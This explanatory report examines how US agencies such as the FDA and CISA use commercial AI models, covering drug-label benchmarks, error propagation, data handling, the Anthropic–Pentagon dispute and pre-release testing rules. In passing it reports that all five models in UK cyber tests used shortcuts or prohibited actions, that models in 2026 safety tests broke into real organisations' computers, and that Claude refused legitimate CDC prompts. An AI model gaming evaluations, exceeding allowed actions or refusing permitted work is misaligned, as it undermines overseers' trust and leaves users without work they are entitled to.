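The most relevant measurements come from *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test that researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington developed with the FDA. FDA staff who assess generic drugs compare them with approved drugs, which involves finding exact details in long drug labels. The test has more than 17,000 questions about 700 labels.

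A language model wrote the questions and reference answers from selected sections of the labels. FDA experts reviewed 50 early questions, and the researchers used the experts' comments to build an automatic filter for the rest. Some questions needed information from one section and others from two. A third group had no answer in the label, so the model being tested was supposed to decline to answer.

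Ten models took the test, including versions of GPT and Claude. These are their average scores on the answerable questions:

| What the model received | Correct, one section | Correct, two sections |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 22% | 34% |
| The question and the complete label | 53% | 40% |
| The question and the right passages | 79% | 74% |

The middle row is closest to how an FDA assessor would use a model. The complete label contained everything the model needed, but the scores were much lower than when the researchers picked out the right passages, so finding the evidence was a large part of the difficulty.

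Retrieval, which is meant to solve this problem, can also miss relevant passages. Xiong and colleagues tested three search methods, and the best was an ordinary keyword search, which ranked passages by the words they shared with the question. Its top ten results included 80% of the relevant passages for one-section questions and 88% for two-section questions, so a model that received only those results would have lacked some of the evidence.

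The citations were often wrong or incomplete. The researchers scored them from 0 to 1, based on the share of cited passages that were right and the share of right passages that the model cited. The best scores were 0.53 for one-section questions and 0.46 for two-section questions, which is evidence that a citation does not guarantee a correct answer. The scores are probably somewhat too harsh, because labels repeat facts and a model could lose marks for citing a different passage that said the same thing.

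The accuracy figures may also be too low, because another language model graded the answers and some questions were faulty. On average, human annotators agreed with about 80% of the filter's decisions to accept a question, or 92% excluding the two-section questions. Some of the apparent mistakes in the bottom row of the table may therefore be faults in the test.

Many wrong answers may also have been refusals, which are less dangerous than made-up answers. The leading models declined about 99% of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined questions they could have answered. This may explain why GPT-5.2 got fewer of the two-section questions right with the label (42%) than without it (45%).

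Elsa now uses a Gemini model, and none of the ten models tested was a Gemini model. The results therefore show how hard the task is for language models but do not give an error rate for Elsa. A model trained for the task might do better. FDA's *Large Language Models for Interrogating Drug Labels* (2026) describes how Russ Altman, one of the Stanford researchers, and his colleagues trained a publicly available model on part of the test and kept the rest to check it. Drug labels are public, so this kind of training does not require companies' confidential data.

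### How accurately models extract facts from drug reviews

A smaller study, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Performance in FDA Regulatory Science*, tested whether three models, including a Gemini model, could extract facts about clinical trials and approved uses from FDA drug reviews. The reviews covered antibiotics approved for complicated urinary tract infections between 2010 and 2025. Two investigators independently checked 324 responses against FDA guidance and settled their disagreements by discussion.

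| Model | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37.0% |

Hallucination was the most common kind of error. Short, direct questions produced correct answers 59% of the time, while detailed instructions that referred to FDA guidance did so 44% of the time. More thorough instructions can make the answers worse, so an agency needs to test the standard instructions it gives a model. FDA officials said at the conference Turow attended that checking prompts is part of quality assurance.

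If each model gave a third of the responses, Gemini's score is based on 108 answers, and its true rate could plausibly be about nine percentage points higher or lower. Google has since released newer models. Still, a tool that gets a third of such facts wrong would be of little use without careful checking.

The two investigators provided the standard for marking the models, so the study does not show how many mistakes people would make on the same task. *FDARxBench* also mainly compares models with one another. Rodman argues that an agency should compare the tool's performance with that of human users. People also make mistakes in long files, and a tool that is wrong 5% of the time could still be an improvement if tired reviewers are wrong 8% of the time. The most useful comparison would be between reviewers who use Elsa and reviewers who don't.

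### What REN Bench can check

The FDA has its own testing system, REN Bench, which Turow describes as an automated framework for validating language models' outputs against the agency's datasets. In her account of the conference, she gives no results and does not say which models the agency has tested or what score a model needs before staff can use it.

A test of this kind works well when the agency already knows the right answer. For instance, REN Bench could include the question about how many drugs of a certain class are approved for children, and the FDA could run it whenever it changed models. It would be harder to test whether a summary of a 500-page application left out the one result that should worry the reviewer, because an expert would first have to decide what a good summary must contain.

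Judging the quality of evidence is harder still. Steven Musser, an FDA official responsible for food research, told the conference that AI does not assess it. AI may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without considering which studies were better designed. This matters because the FDA also uses AI to help assess the toxicity of substances from published research. Each question in REN Bench would also need to be asked several times, because the answers vary.

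For the simpler task of redacting confidential business information from documents requested by the public, FDA officials said that AI reached 98% accuracy. If this means that it found 98% of the confidential passages, a file with 500 such passages would still have 10 left exposed. Tiffany Branch, another official, said that AI had made processing these requests 85% more efficient (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*). That figure measures efficiency rather than accuracy. The agency receives about 12,000 requests a year, so even a low error rate could affect many of them.

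Elsa's safest use may be finding documents for people to read themselves. Officials said staff used to spend about half their time gathering information for reviews. If Elsa finds the right files and the reviewer reads them, a misleading summary does less harm, though Elsa could still miss relevant files.

### Health records and other agencies

Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA* also reports increases at other US health agencies. Between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, the number of AI uses listed in the health department's inventory rose by 87% at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and by 51% at NIH. The inventory counts projects, so these increases do not show how well the tools work. Turow mentions Regulus, an AI initiative at the European Medicines Agency, but gives no results for it.

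The FDA's plans for real-time clinical trials would extend the use of AI from regulatory files to patients' records. In *Insider Views on the FDA’s Evolving Relationship with AI* (Borfitz, 2026), Vid Desai, a former chief information officer of the agency, describes how AI agents would search electronic health records for possible side effects and report them directly to regulators. Desai estimates that this could capture 95% of side effects, compared with 3% to 5% now, but he expects many false positives.

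Because most records contain no side effect, an agent with a low error rate can still produce more false reports than true ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 records described a real side effect, an agent that found 95% of them would report 950. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the other 99,000 records, it would add 1,980 false reports, so about two-thirds of its reports would be false. Desai thinks the FDA is good at analysing such reports, but the agency would need enough people to do it.

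### How errors spread and get past reviewers

When systems are linked, one mistake can affect several pieces of work. Elsa might misread a side-effect report, for example, and put the wrong number of cases into a summary. Another agent could then use the summary to make a chart, and a reviewer could copy the chart into an assessment. Each document would seem to confirm the others, although all relied on the same misreading. Athni warns that finding and correcting such errors could make reviews slower instead of faster.

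Small error rates add up when a task has several steps. If an agent gets each of five steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the task correctly only 77% of the time. Checking the result of each step before the next one begins would catch some mistakes early but take more of the reviewer's time.

Reviewers may check less carefully as they become used to a tool. Rodman says that people tend to trust AI systems and that having a person review everything works less well than it sounds. Citations could make this worse if reviewers treat them as a sign that someone has already checked the answer. Thorough checking can also remove much of the time a tool saves, because a reviewer has to read the original document to be sure that a summary has missed nothing important.

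Athni warns of a gradual loss of skill, but this is a prediction, and the effect has not been measured at the FDA. The agency could test it by having reviewers assess some files without Elsa each year and comparing their work over time.

Staff cuts reduce the number of people who can check a language model's output. In June 2025, two months after the mass dismissals at the FDA, the agency missed its deadline for deciding on a drug made by KalVista Pharmaceuticals. According to the company, the FDA attributed the delay to a heavy workload and limited resources (PharmExec, *Can AI Accelerate Clinical Review at FDA?*, 2025).

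New staff cannot quickly replace experienced reviewers. "You can't train a generation of reviewers overnight," said Khushboo Sharma, another former FDA official quoted by Borfitz. Desai estimates that the number of submissions doubled over the past 20 years and will probably double again over the next 20. He thinks their volume and complexity are growing faster than AI's ability to help.

A simple calculation shows how these problems combine. The number of errors that survive a review is:

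surviving errors = errors in the output × (1 − share of output checked × share of errors noticed when checking)

The figures below are illustrative and assume that Elsa has produced 1,000 statements and that reviewers choose which ones to check at random.

| Situation | Errors in the output | Output checked | Errors noticed | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers check everything | 100 | 100% | 90% | 10 |
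| They have time to check only half | 100 | 50% | 90% | 55 |
| They also come to trust the tool too much | 100 | 50% | 60% | 70 |
| Staff cuts then halve the amount they check | 100 | 25% | 60% | 85 |
| Retrieval halves the errors but makes them harder to spot | 50 | 100% | 60% | 20 |

In the last row, Elsa makes half as many errors as in the first, but twice as many go uncorrected. So a better model score on a test like REN Bench would not be enough to show that the FDA's reviews had become more reliable.

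Reviewers can improve on these results by checking the most important statements first, such as those about doses and deaths. Walsh also pointed out that several people review the agency's work before publication. This helps if the later reviewers check the draft against the original documents, since they are unlikely to notice that it misstates a source if they read only the draft.

The FDA says its experts verify everything Elsa produces, which would put the agency in the first or last row of the table. It could find out which by inserting known errors into a sample of Elsa's summaries and recording how many the reviewers notice during an ordinary working week. The agency would then have to remove those errors before anyone used the summaries in a decision.

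## What happens to the data and the work when an agency relies on a commercial model?

An agency that rents a model sends its data through an outside company's computers and builds its work on a product that can change or disappear. The FDA faced both problems in 2026, when it had to replace the model inside Elsa because of a dispute between the model's supplier and the Pentagon.

### Where a patient record goes

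Suppose an FDA reviewer asks for a summary of a report about one patient's side effects. If the model runs in a cloud provider's data centre, the record usually takes this route:

1. The reviewer or a search program selects the record. The agency's access rules determine which records each person can open, and software can remove names and other identifying details before anything leaves the agency.
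2. The agency's software encrypts the text and sends it to the data centre. FedRAMP applies here, and authorisation at its High level means that the cloud service has met the scheme's strictest security requirements.
3. The model processes the text and writes an answer. This does not alter the model, so the record will not turn up in the next user's answers. A no-training term in the contract stops the supplier from using the text to train a later model.
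4. The service may keep the question and answer in a log, for example to look for misuse. Retention terms limit how long the log lasts and who can read it.
5. The answer goes back to the reviewer, who may copy it into other documents. The agency's access rules apply again, and an audit trail can show which files the answer came from.

Source code takes the same route. At the first step, software should remove any passwords programmers have left in the code, just as it removes patients' names. The model's answer can be more sensitive than the prompt, because it may describe an unrepaired flaw. By default, Anthropic keeps a log of Mythos prompts and responses for 30 days, which would leave a copy of such findings outside the agency. CISA has not said whether it has an exemption.

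A secure data centre does not guarantee the other protections, because a supplier could run one and still train on its customers' data. Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, a column for companies that run clinical trials, point out that the ban on training was the FDA's own decision, not a feature of Claude. Gemini and ChatGPT Enterprise have similar defaults, but the agency has to check retention and logging again in each new environment. When the column appeared in March 2026, Gemini had FedRAMP High authorisation through two Google products, while ChatGPT Enterprise was still going through the process.

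How much a supplier can see depends largely on who runs the model. Anthropic makes a version of Claude, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, records that the company could not see the Defense Department's prompts to Claude Gov. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything.

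The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, but they can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the CDC, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this. The court's order does not describe the prompts, but an agency that studies dangerous diseases will ask questions that a filter meant for the general public might block.

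Data can also reach the wrong people inside an agency. Turow explains that the FDA is not allowed to use one company's application to inform its review of another's. The agency's awkward, separate systems used to help keep applications apart, but the HALO platform has merged many of those systems. While reviewing one company's application, a reviewer might ask Elsa how manufacturers usually solve a certain problem and receive a competitor's trade secret in the answer, and the two companies might never find out.

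The FDA has tools that limit what each centre and type of user can see. An audit trail would also help if someone regularly checked it for searches that cross from one company's files to another's. At the time of Turow's account, HALO did not include patients' electronic health records from outside the agency.

### What a model can reveal about its training data

A contract term that bars the vendor from training on an agency's data matters because models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and repeat them word for word. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) examined 1,800 passages written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed that 604 came from its training data. Dozens contained people's names or contact details. The researchers chose passages that seemed likely to be memorised, so the proportion in ordinary use is far lower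 than a third.

Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data. Both studies are good evidence that memorisation happens, but not of how often it happens in current models, because the models they tested are now old.

NIH has rules about this risk for the genetic data in its controlled-access repositories, which researchers may use only for projects NIH has approved. A 2025 notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, bars researchers from sharing a generative model trained on these data with people who lack approval, and from keeping it after the project ends. The general terms of access also forbid passing the data to anyone without approval, which would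 rule out pasting them into a public chatbot. These rules protect DNA donors but make it harder for other scientists to check or reuse a model.

Removing names gives less protection than it might seem to. Rocher and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, calculated that 15 demographic details would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Making some of these details less precise, such as dates of birth, lowers the risk. But a report of side effects might mention a rare disease and a hospital in a small town, and a neighbour could recognise the patient from that alone. A genome can identify a person without any other details.

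### Why agencies stopped using Claude

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that existing law was not written with AI-enabled mass surveillance in mind.

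Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces that he is labelling the company a supply chain risk |
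| 3 March | Hegseth formally makes the designation, using two different laws |
| 26 March | A federal court in California blocks the president's order and one designation while the case continues |
| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| Mid-June | The administration restricts foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both models |
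| About 1 July | The administration lifts those restrictions |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

The Pentagon gave the government's reasons in a memo written on 2 March. It warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and said this risk had grown when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Thayer (2026) makes a more general case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that the military faces uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses of it.

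Thayer's argument is a good reason for the military to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why drug reviewers had to stop using Claude too, since Anthropic's two restrictions had nothing to do with their work. The memo's technical claim was also weak, because the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model already running on the department's systems. To change it, the company would have to supply a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use.

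The president's order allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War", but the health agencies acted within days. HHS disabled Claude almost at once, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. HHS staff received instructions on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so the department was still working out which tasks relied on Claude when it had to turn the model off.

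An agency can also depend on a model through a contractor. According to the court, one of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competitor's model to carry out a contract with the FDA. That dependence would not have appeared in a list of the agency's own software licences.

### The shutdown in June

In June, for a different reason, the administration told Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers to comply, as Finley reports. The government acted because it considered the models' potential to bypass their security restrictions a danger to national security, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

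Anthropic replied that the concern did not justify the measures. The security specialists who called Mythos "not uniquely good" also warned that taking away strong defensive tools without a good reason was dangerous. The administration and the company ended the dispute a few weeks later by agreeing on safeguards (CBS News, *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*).

After the February order, the agencies themselves removed a product that still worked. In the June shutdown, the supplier turned it off, so even customers with a valid contract and no dispute with anyone lost access. Both interruptions began with a government decision and had nothing to do with how well the models performed.

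### Where the law stood in December 2026

The two courts reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the president's order and one of the designations were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government should have let the company respond before acting. Agencies can still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic under her ruling.

The D.C. Circuit in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Defense Department work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security tasks.

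The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the laws. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system. The law in the Washington case also covers a company that might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority decided that this does not require bad intentions. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as looking at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress meant the law for deliberate, deceptive sabotage. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, worries that a supplier could now be treated as a risk for openly enforcing its contract terms.

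Lin also found violations of free speech and due process, but the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

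Under these rulings the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic, while a civilian health agency may use Claude but does not have to. Further appeals could change this, so an agency choosing a model for several years of work has to allow for that possibility.

### Elsa's move from Claude to Gemini

Elsa's design made changing the model a large job. The consulting firm Deloitte built the system, and Chew and Yang say that its document stores, search software and prewritten instructions were all tuned to Claude. Gemini was already available inside Elsa when staff learned that it would become the main model, which gave the FDA a head start. The California court blocked the president's order after four weeks, but the FDA did not go back to Claude. By late May, Athni described the move to Gemini as already done.

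Published accounts disagree about which company's cloud the first version of Elsa used. Chew and Yang name Amazon's GovCloud, while Athni names Google Cloud. Amazon is more likely, because the FDA's June 2025 launch announcement described a "high-security GovCloud environment". GovCloud is Amazon's name for its government service, although people sometimes use the word more loosely. Athni wrote after the change of model and may have been describing the newer arrangement.

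If Elsa stayed in the same cloud, the FDA mainly had to test a new model. If Elsa moved from Amazon to Google, the agency also had to confirm where the data would be stored, who could access it and whether the old copies had been deleted.

### What to test again after a change of model

Changing the model can affect several parts of a retrieval system like Elsa.

| Part of the system | What may go wrong | What to test |
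|---|---|---|
| Document search | The new model may need more or shorter passages | Whether the right passages reach the model |
| Prewritten instructions | Wording that suited Claude may work badly with Gemini | Accuracy on every standard task |
| Citations | The model may cite the wrong passage or too few | Whether the cited passages support the answer |
| Refusals | The model may decline proper questions, or answer without evidence | Questions with and without an answer in the files |
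| Data controls | The new service may keep logs for longer | Contract terms and the actual settings |

Chew and Yang say that the FDA had to re-engineer the entire system, but this may overstate the work needed on the search. Many systems use an embedding model, separate from the language model, to turn each passage into a list of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. An agency that changes only the language model can keep its existing index. If it also changes the embedding model, it has to rebuild the index, because numbers from two embedding models are not comparable.

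An average score is not enough to show that a change of model is safe. Suppose the old model answered 850 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 870. The new model might have gained 80 correct answers and lost 60 that the old one got right. If those 60 are mostly about drug doses, the change could do more harm than good. Staff may also have learned where the old model was weak, but they would not know where the new one needs closer checking.

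The best way to test a replacement model is to give the old and new models the same questions and review every answer that changed. A sudden ban can make this impossible, because the agency loses the old model before it has finished testing the new one. The agency can prepare by saving the old model's answers to a standard set of questions, along with the passages and instructions the model was given for each. The public accounts of Elsa's move do not describe any such comparison.

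### Reviews that used both models

Some FDA drug reviews probably began with Claude and finished with Gemini. Chew and Yang warn that the official record of such a review could contain inconsistent analyses, which a company might use to challenge the agency's decision in court.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can overturn a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary, for instance because the agency's explanation contradicts the evidence it had. Suppose FDA staff summarise a set of trial reports with Claude in January and find no sign of liver damage, then summarise the same reports with Gemini in April and find three cases. The manufacturer could cite the first summary to challenge a rejection based on liver damage, and a critic could cite the second to challenge an approval.

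The inconsistency would probably not be enough to win the case, because courts give agencies wide latitude and human reviewers also disagree. The FDA would have a strong defence if a reviewer had noticed the conflict, gone back to the trial reports and recorded which summary was wrong. Its defence would be much weaker if nobody had noticed, or if it could not tell which model had produced which summary. Chew and Yang give no example of an actual challenge.

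A simple precaution is to record the model and version with every piece of AI output in a review. The agency could also finish each open review with the model it began with, if that model is still available, or repeat the important analyses with the new one. Chew and Yang advise companies to ask the FDA to notify them if the model changes during a review.

### Several suppliers

The most direct protection against losing a supplier is to have another one ready. After HHS employees lost Claude, they could still use ChatGPT and Gemini, so most could keep asking general questions. Tools built around Claude were harder to replace, and one FDA employee expected to lose 18 months of work.

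A second supplier is much more useful if the agency has already tested that supplier's model on the same tasks. Preparing a second model costs money because each model needs its own instructions, security checks and test results. An agency could limit the cost by keeping a tested replacement only for work that cannot wait, such as reviewing urgent safety reports. It should also make sure that the two models do not share a cloud provider, because one failure could then stop both.

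### Fixed model versions

An agency can ask its supplier not to change the model without notice, so that earlier test results stay valid and old analyses are easier to repeat. A fixed version of a Claude model is technically simple to provide, because the model does not change on its own after deployment and the supplier has to replace the whole model to update it.

Suppliers retire old models, so an agency may lose the version it relies on. An agency that keeps one version for years also misses improvements, including fixes for known weaknesses. A contract should therefore set a minimum period of availability and require enough notice to test the replacement. These terms would not have helped in February, when the customer's own government ended the arrangement.

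### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. An agency can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. The developer cannot alter or withdraw the agency's copy, although the government could still ban its use, as it did with Claude.

An agency that runs a model itself takes on work that a supplier would otherwise do. It needs suitable computers and people who can run them, and it has to secure the system, watch for misuse and decide when to replace the model. Its model may also be less capable than the best commercial product, which matters more for finding subtle software flaws than for sorting documents.

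The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge made little use of open models. The contest's rules were probably one reason, since running an open model would have used up a team's cloud budget and left its separate budget for commercial models unspent. The donated credits also favoured commercial models. The contest is therefore poor evidence of how well a system built mainly on open models would have done.

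Team Atlanta used a small open model only to pick out code for a patching agent, which suggests a sensible use for such models. A small model trained for one narrow task can be good enough, and the agency can test it thoroughly because the task varies little. Stanford researchers took a similar approach in health when they trained a publicly available model on questions about drug labels.

| Problem | Tested second supplier | Fixed version | Open-weight model on the agency's computers |
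|---|---|---|---|
| The government bans one supplier | Helps | Does not help | Helps, unless the ban covers that model |
| A supplier suspends its service | Helps | Helps only if the agency controls the copy | Helps |
| A supplier changes its model | Gives the agency an alternative | Helps until the version retires | Helps |
| Records must not leave the agency | Does not help | Does not help | Helps |

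For most agencies, a tested second supplier and a fixed version of each model would prevent the worst disruption at a reasonable cost. Open-weight models make most sense where the data are too sensitive to send to a supplier, such as genomes or details of unpatched software flaws. With either approach, the agency should own its test questions, instructions and document index, because it will need them when it has to change models.

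## Which tests and rules apply before and during use, and have they held?

An agency that switches to a new model has to test how often it is wrong on the agency's own work, because pre-release tests by developers, government institutes and independent evaluators mostly check whether a model is dangerous. In 2026 some of these safety tests were themselves dangerous, because the models broke into real organisations' computers.

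### Who tests a model before release

Developers test their own models first. They know the models best, but they also have products to sell.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. It looks for national security risks, mainly whether a model could help someone with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the Biden administration started this testing and modelled it on the work of European and British institutes.

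Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work. Developers let it switch off the filters that normally block harmful requests, so its scores are closer to a model's full ability than to what the public version will do.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, also investigates incidents inside companies. Two METR staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR depends on companies' invitations to do this work. It acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

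### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the version that CISA later received, soon after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as more capable than earlier ones, especially in attacks that take many steps.

AISI uses two main kinds of test. One is a set of 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. These tasks include breaking encryption, attacking a website and exploiting a known type of flaw. The other is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step break-in at a company. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system.

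| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level short tasks, average pass rate | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones, completed attacks | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, completed attacks | 3 of 10 | None |

The short-task scores come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded twice on The Last Ones. AISI later reported three successes.

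GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the short tasks and Mythos Preview did better on the ranges, so an agency could not choose between them from a single score. The range results are also imprecise, because six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 31% and 83%.

Mythos Preview's range scores come from a newer version than the one AISI first tested. Both versions had the same name, but the newer one completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. An agency that relies on a published score therefore has to check which version was tested.

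The simulated networks were small, and the intruder already had access when each attack began. According to AISI, the networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. A high score shows that the model can attack a weakly protected network, but not that it could get through a well-defended one.

The scores are an even weaker guide to how well a model can search an agency's code for flaws. A model can succeed on a range with one good idea after many bad ones, but in a code scan a reviewer has to spend time on every bad idea it reports. Some successes may also not reflect the intended skill. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models used shortcuts or prohibited actions in AISI's cyber tests.

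AISI ran a test closer to the problem an agency faces. For two weeks, its engineers and security staff used several frontier models to look for insecure settings in a test copy of the institute's research platform. AISI found and fixed several real problems this way. To get an error rate from such an exercise, an agency would also have to count false alarms and plant insecure settings, as the AI Cyber Challenge planted flaws.

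### What agencies have to check

OMB, the White House budget office, set the main federal rules in two April 2025 memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules. OMB wanted agencies to use more AI but take extra care with uses it calls high-impact.

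A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects on people's rights or safety. ML Strategies (2025), a consultancy, says this single category replaced the Biden administration's several levels of risk and includes decisions about privacy and human health. A legal summary on Mondaq also includes effects on sensitive federal resources.

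For a high-impact use, the agency must test the AI before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it and keep it under human oversight. People must be able to appeal against decisions made with its help, and the agency must collect feedback from users and the public.

The Biden administration had stricter rules for AI uses that affected people's rights. According to the law firm Covington (2025), agencies no longer have to assess effects on fairness, reduce algorithmic discrimination, tell people when a decision harms them or let people opt out. This weakens protection for patients in particular, because a model might summarise one ethnic group's records less accurately than another's, and an average error rate would hide the difference.

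M-25-22 requires agencies' contracts with AI suppliers to let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the AI's performance, as the law firm Hunton explains. The memorandum applies to requests for bids issued after 1 October 2025, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. FDA staff were already using Elsa by then, so these terms did not apply to the original purchase.

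OMB exempts AI in national security systems from M-25-21 and national security purchases from M-25-22. These rules therefore don't cover the NSA's tests on classified systems. A security purpose alone does not exempt CISA's scan of civilian agencies' code.

Much research is not subject to the high-impact checks because OMB's definition of "high-impact" covers only AI whose output is the basis for a decision. An experimental model whose recommendations nobody acts on does not meet that definition. The checks would not apply to an agency that tried a clinical agent on old records, but they would if it let the agent change a patient's prescription.

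### Applying the rules to a code scan and a drug review

Whether CISA's use of Mythos counts as high-impact depends on how the agency acts on the model's reports. If an engineer reproduces each flaw before anyone changes the code, the engineer's finding is arguably the principal basis for the change. But if the agency let the model repair software that runs a veterans' hospital and accepted any patch that passed the automated tests, the model's output would be the principal basis for an action that could affect patients.

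According to Mondaq, the health uses that OMB lists as high-impact include diagnosis, risk assessment, treatment and the medical functions of devices. A clinical agent like those in ADVOCATE would clearly count as high-impact if a federal hospital used it. The memoranda do not bind the private health systems in that programme's trials, because they are not federal agencies.

Elsa is harder to classify because its role depends on how the reviewer uses its output. Suppose an FDA reviewer uses it to summarise 400 reports of side effects. The summary is only a guide if the reviewer then reads the reports. But if the reviewer sees nothing alarming in the summary and stops there, the summary has in practice determined that the drug gets no further attention.

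An agency could satisfy the rules in these two cases as follows:

| Required check | Scanning government code | Summarising side-effect reports |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Plant known flaws in a private copy of the code | Compare summaries with reports that experts have already assessed |
| Impact assessment | Identify the services that a bad patch could interrupt | Identify the patients at risk if a summary omits a death |
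| Monitoring | Record confirmed and rejected findings for each model version | Recheck a random sample every month and after each change of model |
| Human oversight | Have an engineer who knows the code approve each change | Have the reviewer open the original reports before deciding |
| Appeal | Let the system's owner dispute a finding | Let the manufacturer contest a decision |
| Feedback | Ask maintainers which reports wasted their time | Ask reviewers which summaries misled them |

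The FDA's REN Bench could cover some of the testing in the last column. But a requirement to test doesn't set how accurate a model must be, so the agency still has to decide how many omitted deaths it will accept.

Another weakness of the "principal basis" definition is that a tool's classification depends on how much people rely on its output, which can change without anyone deciding that it should. An agency might classify a tool as low-impact because experts check everything, but those experts may check less as they become busier or more trusting. The agency could detect this by recording how often reviewers open the source documents, and apply the stricter rules if they do so less often.

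### Voluntary vetting under Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which also created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, covers models before their release. It directs officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA makes the designation, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*.

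A developer can volunteer a model for this test. If it qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which these provisions cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. TechTarget (2026) questions whether companies that hold or want government contracts will feel free to refuse.

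OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to a framework at the White House in early August. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish it, so the public cannot see which models it covers or where the thresholds are. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test, but a hospital, or an agency without access to the results, cannot tell which tests a vetted model has passed.

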